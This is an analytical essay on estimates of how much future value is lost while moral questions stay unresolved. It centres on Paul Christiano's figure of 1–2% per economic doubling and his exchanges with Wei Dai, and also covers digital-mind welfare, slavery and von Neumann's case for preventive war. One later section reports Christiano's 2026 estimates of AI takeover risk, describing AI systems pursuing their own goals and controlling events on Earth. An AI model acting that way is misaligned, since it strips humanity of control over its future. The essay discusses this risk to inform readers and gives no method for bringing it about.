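# How much of the future's value is lost while moral and philosophical questions stay unresolved

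## What is being estimated, and in what units

Societies make lasting decisions while large moral questions remain open, such as whose welfare counts and how much weight to give people who do not yet exist. A society that acts on a wrong answer may permanently lose part of its future's potential value. A few philosophers and AI researchers have tried to estimate that loss. Their estimates are rough guesses, and they are hard to compare without knowing what each is a percentage of and what period it covers.

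One unresolved moral question is how much the welfare of digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, should count. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 50% chance that someone will have created one by 2050. If the first is created through machine learning by 2040, the median forecast was that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Participants also expected the public to underestimate that capacity significantly. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already find the subject important, so the forecasts may not represent the views of experts at large.

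The numbers could grow that fast because software is easy to copy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) adds that digital minds might run thousands of times faster than human brains and need far less income to live well. It compares three ways of dividing the world's resources. If humans keep everything, nearly all attainable value is lost on a total utilitarian view, which measures a world by the sum of welfare in it. If digital minds get everything, humanity perishes. If digital minds get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%, the result is about 99.99% as good as the best option for the utilitarian, and perhaps 90% or more as good for an ordinary human, because total wealth would be so enormous. So a good compromise may exist, but a society that felt sure of its answer would have little reason to look for it.

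People could err by giving digital beings too few rights or too many. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes two possible futures. In one, humans own digital beings as they now own software, and leave them far worse off than they might have been. In the other, digital beings get the vote, soon outnumber everyone else and end up running society. If something about human values is distinctively important, the second future might lose almost everything worthwhile.

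Companies and legislatures are already acting on their answers to whether AI systems can be conscious. In the autumn of 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, repeated that current systems cannot suffer, while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, treats the matter as uncertain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts twelve US states where lawmakers have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal status or declare that they are not conscious. Four have passed, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (2026) argues that personhood for today's frontier systems would be unjustified and disastrous. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that the state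 laws close the question permanently. That seems too strong, since a legislature can repeal a statute. Such arrangements affect the far future only if they become practically impossible to undo (lock-in), for instance because they have shaped who holds power and what later generations believe.

The central estimates of how much value we lose to such mistakes come from an online exchange between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for many years about unsolved problems in philosophy and what they mean for AI. Christiano guessed that deficiencies in our best understanding reduce the value of the future by 1–2% each time the world economy doubles. Dai suspected that the true figure could be much higher.

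### Measuring value with gambles

Value has no standard unit, so "1% of the value of the future" needs a defined scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow a method from decision theory. They first fix two points on the scale, assigning 1 to the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and 0 to extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity.

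Every other future then finds its place by comparison with a gamble. Call the best feasible future B, extinction E and the future in question F. Look for the probability p at which a guarantee of F would be exactly as good as a gamble that yields B with probability p and E otherwise. That probability is the value of F:

v(F) = p exactly when F is as good as (p chance of B, 1 − p chance of E).

A future is worth half as much as the best feasible one if it is as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. Someone who prefers a guaranteed peaceful and prosperous solar system to a 90% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of extinction values that solar system at more than 0.9. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. If extinction is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and some dystopia, that dystopia has a value of −1.

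*No Easy Eutopia* explains in a footnote that a person may think a gamble more valuable than a certainty and still think it wrong to run such a risk on other people's behalf. Non-consequentialists, who deny that the right act is always the one with the best results, can therefore use the scale too.

Some moral views do not fit this method. It requires a view that can compare any two prospects (completeness) and never ranks them in a circle (transitivity). It also requires that no outcome be so good or so bad that a change in the odds could never make up for it (continuity), and that mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison not change the ranking (independence). The view that a contemplative civilisation and an adventurous one are incomparable violates completeness, and the view that no amount of happiness can outweigh a single life of torture violates continuity. Some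 philosophers also reject the idea of impartial goodness. They think things can be good for someone but not good full stop, so on their view there is no ranking of futures to measure.

Using extinction as the zero point is also a problem. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that people disagree about whether early extinction would be very bad, or bad at all. On a person-affecting view, which considers only how things go for people who will exist anyway, the absence of future generations may be no great loss. On views that put relieving suffering far above creating happiness, extinction may even be an improvement. If extinction is as good as the best feasible future, the two fixed points have the same value and the scale can't measure anything between them. If extinction is better, the scale gives better futures lower scores. People who hold these views can still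 regard a bad future as a loss, but they need a different pair of fixed points to measure it, and most of the percentages in this debate do not carry over.

### A fraction of what

Greaves uses "the value of the future" to mean what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Since nobody knows how the future will turn out, an estimate made today has to use expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. The loss can be stated as a fraction of the future's expected value on the present course or of the value of the best feasible future, and these two denominators can differ greatly.

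Suppose, using invented numbers, that the expected value of the future is 0.20 on the scale above, and that a mistaken and irreversible decision about the rights of digital minds lowers it to 0.18. The loss of 0.02 is 10% of the original expected value and 2% of the value of the best feasible future. If the expected value had started at 0.05, the same loss would be 40% of it, but still 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Two people could then agree on every fact and value and still report figures that differ twentyfold. The choice of denominator hardly matters if the expected value is close to that of the best feasible future.

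Christiano does not specify whether each loss is a fraction of the future's original value or of what remains. In the exchange with Dai, he wrote of the value of the future. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he told Daniel Filan that he thinks in terms of "the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost", and added that there cannot be many 20% hits before no potential remains. Five such hits leave nothing if each takes a fifth of the original potential, but about 33% if each takes a fifth of what is left. The second reading makes more sense for losses that arrive one after another, so the loss rate can be defined as the expected fraction of the future's *remaining* value that humanity permanently loses per unit of time.

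A loss of "potential" can also mean either a fall in the future's expected value or a fall in the value of the best future still possible. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, with a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best future is still possible, so potential in the second sense has not fallen. But expected value has fallen by about 99%, if life under the regime has zero value on the scale and an overthrow would restore the earlier prospects. The fall in expected value is surely what matters, so the loss should always be measured that way, even when it is expressed as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

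That denominator also has to stay at its value from before the disaster. If we recalculated the best feasible future after the dictator's takeover, the 99.99th percentile of all outcomes would be the 99th percentile of the worlds in which the regime fell. The denominator would be only slightly smaller, so it would hardly reflect the catastrophe.

### Years, subjective years and doublings

Measuring a rate per calendar year works well only while the world changes at a steady pace, which Christiano does not expect. He told Filan that large changes once took hundreds of years and now take perhaps 20 to 50. He expects to see a time when they take a couple of years, and later a couple of months, with AI systems doing most of the work. A great deal of thinking would happen in the short calendar time before then.

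A subjective year is the amount of thinking and change in a year of present-day civilisation, however little calendar time it takes. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if an individual digital mind has thousands of years of experience in one calendar year, the well-being it gains from living longer should be measured in experienced years. Much the same reasoning applies to a civilisation, except that the relevant quantity is thought and change rather than experience.

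Suppose, again as an illustration, that a civilisation loses 1% of its remaining value per subjective year, and that everything in it speeds up a hundredfold. A subjective year now takes less than four calendar days. Over one calendar year the civilisation loses about 63% of the value it had left, since 0.99 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.37. It makes mistakes at the same rate per decision as before, but it makes more decisions per calendar year, so an observer who measured the loss only in calendar time would wrongly conclude that its moral judgement had collapsed.

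The choice of clock also affects what one blames on AI. Christiano gave the example of a nuclear war that would have taken hundreds of years to come about but instead happens within a couple of years. To people living through those years, it looks like a disaster that AI caused. From the AI systems' perspective, many generations of change have passed and one of many coordination problems went badly. He compared blaming AI for the war to calling nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution. He thought this was a reasonable way to do the accounting, though it also attributes nearly everything that happened afterwards to the industrial revolution.

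Subjective years are hard to observe, so a more practical unit is the doubling, the time the world economy takes to double in size. At recent growth rates, a doubling takes about 20 years and contains about 20 subjective years, so a loss of 1% per doubling is about 0.05% per subjective year. The two units are easy to confuse. Christiano asked what fraction of the future's value we sacrifice each subjective year, then gave his answer per doubling.

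The conversion is also not fixed. An economy can double by building more of the same factories, with little new thought, and thinking can advance quickly while limited materials and energy hold back output. A doubling of the economy is a fair proxy for change in general, but a poorer one for how much moral reflection people have done in that time.

### Getting it wrong by whose standard

Moral error can cause a loss only if there is something to be wrong about. Moral realists think there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes, and that philosophical progress means discovering them. On this view, if digital minds matter as much as humans do, a society that treats them as tools is mistaken even if everyone in it is content. The loss is the difference in value between the future that society gets and the one it would have got by acting on the truth.

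Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. For them, progress means working out what we would value if we knew more and had thought longer. Humanity can fall short on either reading. In the interview, Christiano said that a realist asks whether we converge on moral truth, and that anyone else can still ask, "Are we happy with the people we become?"

An anti-realist can't judge the loss by the views people end up with, because people who have gone down a bad path will by then approve of where they are, as Christiano pointed out, and there will be no outsider to call for another attempt. The standard has to come from a process of reflection that we would endorse now. Even this may not give a single answer. Christiano said it would scare him to learn that the world with AI and the world without it converge on different views of what is good, because he would not know which was right. A realist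 would say that at most one view is right. An anti-realist may have to accept that the size of the loss depends on which process of reflection one starts from.

Most people who think about these matters have some confidence in each of several conflicting moral views. This moral uncertainty directly affects the arithmetic. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a pleasant future confined to our solar system and three equally likely moral views. On one view, value keeps growing with every additional galaxy of flourishing life, so this future is worth 0.0001. On the other two, value levels off, and the same future is worth 0.8. The plain average is about 0.53.

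But the plain average assumes that the step from extinction to the best feasible future is equally large on all three views, and nothing in the views supports that. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this assumption leads to an absurdity. When astronomers learned in the 1920s that the reachable universe was over a billion times bigger than they had supposed, anyone who averaged this way would have had to give the first view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices whose effects were of a known size. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods on which the step counts for more on the first view than on the others. These methods put the value of the solar-system future below 0.53, which raises the estimate of what humanity would lose by settling for it.

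## The estimate of one to two per cent per doubling

Christiano made his estimate in the comments under his post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, which was online by July 2019 and probably dates from early 2018. In the post, he suggested that nuclear weapons took about four years to develop and another four to overtake conventional explosives by a wide margin, when the economy took 20 years to double. He thought a four-year lead in such weapons amounted to a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the power to impose one's will on every rival.

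Dai replied that the mathematician John von Neumann had apparently thought so too, and had wanted the United States to use its lead. Dai guessed that the government held back because killing millions of people was politically unacceptable when no one could call it self-defence. But perhaps Americans who had reflected long enough to learn what they valued would have wanted a first strike, or the threat of one, either to control more of the universe or to lower the risk of a later catastrophe. In that case, they may have lost a great deal through moral confusion. Dai offered this as an example in a long-running disagreement with Christiano about how bad it would be if AI systems could gather resources and keep humans in control, but could not help to solve moral and philosophical problems.

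Other commenters doubted that the United States could have used its lead. It had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948, and its bombers were slow. If these commenters are right, the United States gave up little by holding back, whatever its real values were.

Christiano accepted the example as reasonable and asked how large such losses are in general. Off the top of his head, he estimated a loss of 1–2% per doubling from gaps in the best available understanding, plus another 1–2% from problems that AI might bring faster than it helps to solve them. Dai suspected that one open question, how to divide resources between saving, consumption and altruism, might by itself cause a loss of more than 10%.

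Christiano compared his figure with two others to explain why he was not very worried. He expected to lose 10–20% of the future's value to "AI risk proper", by which he seemed to mean the danger that people build powerful AI systems that do not do what they want. He also put the risk of extinction from other technologies at 0.1–1% in "the marginal pre-AGI years", the extra years before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do) if it arrived later. He called all these numbers "very made up" and said that just thinking about the overall structure of the problem could change his view.

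### Two earlier guesses

Christiano had discussed the question with Dai at least twice before. One exchange took place in the comments on a sequel to *Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Yudkowsky published the sequel on 8 May 2013, but the comments were probably written two or three years later, because they concern act-based agents, a kind of AI design that Christiano was working on in the middle of that decade. These agents choose each action by what their users would want at that point, so their designers do not first have to settle what is ultimately valuable.

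In that exchange Christiano guessed that humanity would do many centuries' worth of thinking, at the present rate, before it really needed right answers to such questions. He thought the issues he could name might together make a 5% difference in expectation over the next few hundred subjective years, but called this "a pretty unstable estimate". When Dai asked whether technology would have reached its limits by then, Christiano said no, since 200 subjective years probably amounted to only 5–10 more doublings of the economy.

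The second exchange began with Armstrong (2016), *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, posted on 15 September, which discussed AI systems that infer what people want from their behaviour. Armstrong argued that such a system would have to do moral philosophy exactly as a human would, and do it well, though nobody can define what that means. In the comments, which date from about the same time, Christiano listed some matters on which a lack of philosophical understanding might lead to losses: how to trade haste against extinction risk, how to deal with the possibility of strange physics, and how to bargain effectively. He tentatively thought the total loss from philosophical error was "modest over the next subjective century".

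### Converting and compounding the estimate

Christiano equates 200 subjective years with 5–10 doublings, so one doubling takes 20–40 years. The lower end matches the 20-year doubling time in his post on nuclear weapons. A loss of 1% over 40 years is 0.025% a year, and a loss of 2% over 20 years is 0.1% a year. Over a century, the loss is between 2.5% and just under 10%. Whether that counts as "modest" depends a good deal on which end of the range one uses.

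The losses compound: if humanity loses a fraction r of the remaining value in each doubling, the share left after n doublings is (1 − r)ⁿ. Christiano did not say that r would stay constant, but the following table assumes it does for illustration.

| Doublings | Economy grows by a factor of | Subjective years | Value left at 1% per doubling | Value left at 2% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20–40 | 99% | 98% |
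| 5 | 32 | 100–200 | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 200–400 | 90% | 82% |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 600–1,200 | 74% | 55% |
| 50 | about 1 quadrillion | 1,000–2,000 | 61% | 36% |

Dai made the same point without the arithmetic, saying that even a 1% loss per doubling becomes substantial over tens of doublings. That many doublings are physically possible. If energy use grew in step with the economy, humanity would use the Sun's entire energy output after about 44 doublings. By then, a constant loss of 1–2% per doubling would have removed between 36% and 59% of the future's value.

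The later estimate is also higher than the earlier one. If "a few hundred" subjective years means 300, the period contains 7.5 to 15 doublings. At 1–2% per doubling, humanity would lose between 7% and 26% of the future's value over that time, compared with Christiano's earlier figure of 5%. Losing 5% over 300 years works out to only 0.3–0.7% per doubling, so the later rate is roughly 1.5 to 6 times as high. He may have become more worried in the meantime. He may also have been counting different things, because the 5% covered the particular issues he could think of, and the later figure was meant to cover everything that the best thinkers have not yet worked out. But he gave both numbers in conversation, with strong warnings, and guesses made that way can be expected to differ by about this much. The three exchanges are also not independent evidence, since they all record the same person's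 intuition at different times.

The estimates differ in how the loss rate changes over time, as well as in size. In the first exchange Christiano expected little loss for centuries, and thought that technological change was a plausible reason why philosophical error would *eventually* become catastrophic. This implies a loss rate that starts low and rises. A flat rate per doubling leaves out this rise, which over long periods matters more than the choice between 1% and 2%. Suppose the rate is 1% for the first ten doublings, 2% for the next ten and 4% for the ten after that. Then 49% of the value remains after 30 doublings, compared with 74% at a steady 1%. If the rate instead starts at 2% and halves after every ten doublings, because people gradually work out the answers, 70% remains, compared with 55% at a steady 2%.

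### Why Christiano expected the loss to be small

Christiano gave most of his reasons in the first of the three exchanges. He wrote that there are many things humanity does not know, and that he assumes errors are not astronomically harmful until someone gives an argument that they are. He granted that the case for an exception is stronger for philosophical problems than for most others, but he had seen no really strong argument that errors about them would do great damage. He thought there was a good case that people would soon build AI systems without knowing how to make them do what we want. He found the arguments about philosophical error more speculative than that case, with lower stakes and less urgency.

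Dai had asked how Christiano could know that the expected costs were small. Dai's own belief that they were large came from intuition, "since I don't really know how to compute expected costs" when much of the uncertainty is moral. This is a serious difficulty for both of them, because there is no agreed way to average over moral views that differ about the stakes. If the calculation cannot be done, Christiano's estimate rests on a presumption, as would any higher number Dai might have offered.

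The presumption seems reasonable for errors in general, since most are local and people notice and repair many of them. It is less convincing for mistakes about what is worth having, because a society that makes one may not notice anything wrong. Christiano did say he was open to a more pessimistic view if someone thought through more scenarios or produced better abstract arguments.

He also thought that few critical choices were near, though he admitted that this view came largely "from not seeing any serious candidates". He thought the expansion into space would be important, but it looked very far away in subjective time, even if not in calendar time. Simulations or values drifting over the generations might also matter, but neither looked very big to him for now.

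Dai responded by asking about future inventions that might let one group alter the course of the universe according to its own understanding of what is right, by winning a decisive war or by destroying civilisation, on purpose or by accident. He argued that unless such inventions come after philosophy has matured, or something like a world government controls them, a philosophical error could be decisive quite early. Christiano considered philosophical error a relatively small contributor to the destruction of the world. As for a decisive war, he supposed the worry was that the winner might care little about the future and might not want to reflect any further. He was willing to discuss that, but at face value it did not make him more concerned about philosophical error than about AI risk.

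That answer is weaker than it looks, because it compares philosophical error with AI risk, whereas Dai had asked whether important choices might come soon. The absence of visible candidates for such a choice is also weak evidence unless people usually recognise critical choices before they make them, and von Neumann's contemporaries disagreed about whether they faced one. The legal and moral status of digital minds would now be an obvious candidate, given forecasts that such minds may exist by mid-century. Christiano did not list it, unless he meant "simulations" to include it.

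Also, many centuries of thinking provide a comfortable margin only if the thinking happens before the choice. If AI systems do it within a few years and most humans can't follow it, people alive today may have no margin.

The third reason concerned disasters such as nuclear war. Dai argued that humanity had already suffered a large expected loss by building huge nuclear arsenals without sufficient safeguards. He thought it may have done so partly because of mistaken answers to philosophical questions, such as how much concern we owe to distant strangers and future people, or how far to prioritise fast technological development. Christiano agreed that philosophical progress would make nuclear trouble less likely, but only very slightly. He thought the effect was orders of magnitude smaller than that of greater peace and stability in the world.

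Christiano added that he and Dai might disagree about the mechanics of this case, which seems right. Leaders who cared much more about future generations might still have built the arsenals, since each side feared that the other would gain an advantage. They might also have spent far more on preventing accidents, which they could have done without weakening their position much. So Christiano's position is plausible for the arms race but less plausible for the missing safeguards. Neither he nor Dai offered historical evidence about what the decision-makers believed or how different beliefs would have changed their actions.

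### What the loss is compared with

Christiano's argument relied heavily on the comparison with AI risk. A loss of 1–2% is five to twenty times smaller than one of 10–20%, but it recurs with every doubling, while the 10–20% is a total. At 2% per doubling, philosophical losses reach 10% after about 5 doublings and 20% after 11. At 1%, they take about 10 and 22 doublings. On Christiano's own figures, losses from philosophical error therefore equal those from AI risk after somewhere between 100 and 900 subjective years.

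Christiano responded that urgency depends on how much value is lost per unit of subjective time, so losses ten doublings away can be left to people living nine doublings from now, who will know more than we do. Dai still wanted AI to reduce the ordinary losses because they add up to so much.

Which of these is the better guide depends on what would happen without any special effort today. Suppose work done now permanently lowers the loss rate from 2% to 1%. Over 30 doublings, this raises the remaining value from 55% to 74%, a gain of 19 percentage points, about as much as humanity would gain by eliminating AI risk on Christiano's numbers. But if later generations would have achieved the same reduction one doubling afterwards, the work done today saves only one doubling's worth of the difference, or about 1%. The estimate of 1–2% per doubling is compatible with both conclusions, so it can't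 settle how much effort philosophy deserves.

Christiano seems to have thought that philosophical error and extinction from other technologies posed dangers of similar size over the same period. He put the risk of extinction at 0.1–1% and the loss from philosophical error at 1–2% per doubling, but these figures cover different periods. If artificial general intelligence were delayed by five years, a quarter of a 20-year doubling, the philosophical loss over those years would be 0.25–0.5%, which is within his range for extinction.

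In the earlier exchange he ranked philosophical error higher still, saying that it scared him more than ineffective public policy, weak mechanisms for coordination, global warming or the dismal state of computer security. Later in the same comment he wrote that he would probably put global peace and stability ahead of resolving philosophical uncertainty. These statements seem to conflict, because coordination and peace are closely connected. They are consistent if the first is about how much damage a problem may do and the second is about how much good a given amount of progress on it would do.

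Christiano based little on this estimate. In a comment on Armstrong's post, he said a higher estimate might make him more enthusiastic about research in philosophy or metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it reliable. He was much more confident that this research and the control of AI systems are separate problems, and that worries about one should not hold back work on the other. Dai did not press him to change course. He wrote that they might disagree about how much Christiano's approach could achieve, but that he knew of no other approach that would be a better use of Christiano's time.

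### Later figures

Christiano has since become much more alarmed about AI. In September 2026, after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and described both as personal judgements (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces three lectures he gave in Toronto in November, speaking only for himself. He opened the first by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

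He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. He thought the odds of a takeover would be roughly a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower, but still expects it to be exceptionally high with realistic policies. He had no quantitative model for any of this, and said that every number in the area is someone's subjective opinion. His time frames also changed. In the first lecture he saw meaningful risk within 6 to 12 months, and the next day within 6 to 18, as BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported.

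The 15% can't be compared directly with the older 10–20%. The older figure was the expected share of the future's value that humanity would lose to AI over all time, while the newer one is the probability of an event within three years. Christiano said in the lecture that much of the risk lies further out. If a takeover would destroy nearly all the future's value, a 15% chance within three years already accounts for most of the old estimate, and the total expected loss must be higher. If a world run by AI systems would keep half the value, the same probability amounts to an expected loss of 7.5%, and the old estimate could still be right.

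He does not appear to have revised the philosophical figure in public. If he still holds it, the gap between his two concerns has probably widened. A greater risk of takeover also reduces the expected loss from philosophical mistakes. If there is a 50% chance of a takeover that destroys everything of value, a loss of 1–2% per doubling in the worlds that escape is an expected loss of only 0.5–1% of what the future would be worth without the risk of takeover.

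But the faster growth he now expects would raise the yearly loss. In the second lecture he said that the world could have billions of AI systems within four years, better than the best humans at everything and far faster at thinking. He put the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at about two-thirds, up from a half two months before, though he had little confidence in the data. The conversion to 0.025–0.1% a year assumes that a doubling takes decades. If the economy doubled every year, the philosophical loss over ten doublings, or one decade, would be 10–18%, nearly the same as his original estimate for AI risk.

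## Errors in the best understanding and errors of everyone else

Christiano's guess of 1–2% per doubling covers only gaps in the best available understanding. He left out mistakes that the best thinkers have already recognized. His example was the Cold War view that nuclear war would be preferable to communist rule ("better dead than red").

An exact definition needs three versions of the same period, such as one doubling. People have the same factual knowledge, technology and resources in all three, and only the philosophical beliefs they act on differ. Let A be the expected value of the future if people act on the beliefs they actually hold, S its expected value if everyone acts on the best understanding available at the time, and C its expected value if everyone acts on the correct answers. (An anti-realist can read "correct" as "what we would accept after a process of reflection that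 we endorse now".) Then:

state-of-the-art loss = (C − S) / C

all-errors loss = (C − A) / C

The difference between the two, (S − A) / C, is the adoption gap. It is the value lost because people do not follow the best understanding there is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 100, S is 98 and A is 90. The state-of-the-art loss is 2%, the adoption gap is 8% and the all-errors loss is 10%. Christiano's estimate could therefore be right even if the world loses 10% of its future's value in every doubling.

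The adoption gap can also be negative. If experts in some period agree on a bad theory and the public sensibly ignores them, A is higher than S.

Neither quantity includes plain selfishness. Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in print in the 1780s but owned slaves until he died. His failure was mostly one of will, so better philosophy would not have corrected it. Many professional ethicists seem to fail in the same way. When researchers compared 198 ethics professors with 375 other academics, the ethicists held somewhat stricter views on matters such as eating meat and giving to charity, but they did not behave significantly better on any of the eight issues studied.

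### Whether to count other people's mistakes

Dai asked Christiano why he deliberately excluded the errors of people who lack a state-of-the-art understanding of philosophy. Christiano agreed that these errors could be a large problem and that it would be good to use AI to address them, but he left them out because they seemed like a separate issue. He noted that people also act on bad empirical views when better ones are available, and he saw no reason to treat philosophy differently in this context, though he did not have a strong view on this.

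The comparison with empirical error is useful but limited. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, points out that many voters and legislators reject evolution and human-caused climate change although nearly all scientists accept them. Someone trying to reduce that kind of error would work on schools, the media and public trust, and would not expect more biology research to help much. But a layperson can find out what biologists think about evolution, while on most moral questions, as Williams also notes, there is no comparable consensus to defer to.

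Dai replied that the two problems belong together because one remedy might solve both. If people understood what makes philosophical reasoning reliable, they could build AI systems that make philosophical progress and that the public has good reason to trust. He thought it would be hard to talk large numbers of people out of their bad philosophical views directly.

He also feared that AI would make ordinary people's errors more harmful. People might use powerful systems to do great damage because of mistaken beliefs, or build those beliefs into systems that then preserve or extrapolate them. In either case, AI could prevent a future in which most people would eventually have corrected themselves.

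Two losses can share a remedy and still be counted separately, as deaths from two diseases are when one vaccine protects against both, so Christiano was entitled to define his number as he did. Dai's second point is a stronger objection to how Christiano used the number. Christiano cited the 1–2% to explain why he was not very worried, and for that purpose the excluded losses matter if AI is likely to make them permanent. Dai asked him how big he thought those losses were, but neither of them gave a figure, so the exchange contains no estimate of the loss from all errors.

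### Slavery and the treatment of animals

History might show how large the adoption gap usually is. If someone published a strong argument against a practice long before it ended, the years before the argument count as a lag in understanding and the years after it as a lag in adoption. For slavery, the length of each lag depends heavily on which argument one picks.

In a surviving sermon from around 380, Bishop Gregory of Nyssa argued against owning human beings at all, because God had made people free and no price could match the worth of someone made in God's image. In 1576 the French jurist Jean Bodin rejected Aristotle's claim that some people are slaves by nature. In 1786 Thomas Clarkson published an essay that described the slave trade in detail and answered its defenders. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, followed by the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888.

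| Published argument | Years until British abolition | Years until US abolition | Years until Brazilian abolition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory of Nyssa, about 380 | about 1,450 | nearly 1,500 | about 1,500 |
| Bodin, 1576 | 257 | 289 | 312 |
| Clarkson, 1786 | 47 | 79 | 102 |

If we count from Clarkson's essay, adoption took 50 to 100 years, and the thousands of years of slavery before that were mostly a failure of understanding. If we count from Gregory, slavery went on for some 1,500 years after someone had explained what was wrong with it. Clarkson's essay is probably the better marker. An argument that almost no expert recognises as good is part of the available understanding only in the sense that somebody has written it down, and few educated people seem to have accepted Gregory's argument in his own time or for many centuries afterwards.

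Publication dates also leave out people who could not publish. Enslaved people could see that something was wrong with slavery without reading Clarkson's prize essay. In 1787, a year after that essay appeared, Ottobah Cugoano, who had been enslaved in Grenada, published a book demanding abolition. The argument took time to spread after 1786, but a good part of the lag came from power and self-interest, which no amount of philosophical persuasion would have removed. Planters had money at stake, and the United States abolished slavery only after a civil war.

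The case of animals is still open, and it is harder to divide between the two kinds of error. The philosopher Porphyry wrote a long defence of abstaining from meat in the third century. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, and Britain outlawed cruelty to cattle 33 years later, in 1822. Peter Singer's article "All Animals Are Equal" appeared in 1974 and Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* in 1983. The European Union's ban on barren cages for laying hens took full effect in 2012, 38 years after Singer's article. But people still kill animals for food in enormous numbers, including about a hundred million pigs a year in the United States, by Williams's figure.

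Whether this is a lag in adoption depends on what the best understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 48% accepted or leaned towards the view that eating meat and other animal products is permissible in ordinary circumstances, 27% the view that products such as milk and eggs are permissible but meat is not, and 18% the view that none of these are. If the 45% who object to meat are right, the world's treatment of animals reflects both kinds of error, because about half the experts are mistaken and most of the public does not follow those who are right. The survey did not cover industrial farming, which a person can condemn while thinking it permissible to eat an animal that has lived well.

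### Von Neumann and preventive war

Nearly everyone now agrees about which side was wrong on slavery, but there is no such agreement about Dai's own example of a costly philosophical error. Von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a notice of William Poundstone's book on von Neumann, reports that Life magazine quoted him in 1950 as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He thought that war with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union was inevitable and that waiting would only make it worse.

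Dai used the case to show that what counts as a decisive strategic advantage depends on one's values. A lead in nuclear weapons is worth much less to a government that will not kill millions of people than to one that will.

Whether the Americans were wrong to hold back depends on what their real values were. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill millions of civilians will see no error in holding back, whatever the consequences. For someone who cares mainly about the very long future, the answer depends on how much a strike would have changed the chance of a later catastrophe.

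That second answer can easily flip when a fact about the world changes, even if the values stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a strike there was a 10% chance of a later war that would destroy all of the future's value, and that a strike had a 50% chance of removing this danger but would itself destroy 1% of that value. The strike then gains 5% and loses 1%, so holding back loses 4%. If the chance of the later war was only 1%, the strike would gain 0.5% and still lose 1%, so holding back would save 0.5%.

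One commenter in the thread applied this point to von Neumann himself, saying he was right if the Cold War had a 90% chance of ending in total nuclear war and humanity was simply lucky, but "totally nuts" if mutual deterrence made peace the natural outcome. The same commenter warned that famous near-misses are poor evidence on this, because both sides had reason to look ready to retaliate while hiding the safeguards that would have stopped them. Scientific American considers ignoring von Neumann's advice a good decision. That verdict is natural now that the war he expected has not happened, but a good outcome cannot by itself show how large the risk was.

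The historical objections are more serious for the example. The American monopoly lasted about four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the Soviet test in August 1949. Besides the small stockpile and the slow bombers, one commenter cited the journalist Eric Schlosser's claim that the United States had barely a dozen bombs in 1948, most of them unusable for lack of maintenance. Others added that much of the Soviet nuclear programme was in secret locations, and that the bombs could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. American planners also did not know how long their lead would last, and some expected 10 or 20 years.

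A defender of the example replied that the stockpile was small because the government had decided not to exploit its lead. With wartime production and a few successful raids on capitals and arms factories, the United States might have forced a surrender. That is possible, but the United States would have had to decide in 1945 to keep fighting, around the time American and Soviet troops met in Germany. By the time Life printed von Neumann's remark, the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb.

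If a successful attack was never feasible, the example shows how a philosophical error could lose a great deal of value, but not that this one did. A threat might have achieved more than an attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell is often said to have advocated preventive war in the same years, and American Heritage groups him with von Neumann. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that this is a misreading, and that Russell proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Von Neumann's views are also disputed. *Explaining the Long Peace* says that one account of how he saw the superpower rivalry has no basis in fact.

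It is unclear which kind of loss the case would illustrate. Dai supposed that public opinion ruled out a first strike. If von Neumann was right, some very able people had the correct answer and everyone else ignored it, which is an adoption gap. If he was wrong, public opinion protected the world from a mistake by its cleverest strategists, and the adoption gap was negative. The most plausible reading seems to be that nobody at the time had a sound way to weigh the deaths of millions against the safety of all later generations. In that case the best understanding was deficient, and the loss, if there was one, is of the kind Christiano meant to count.

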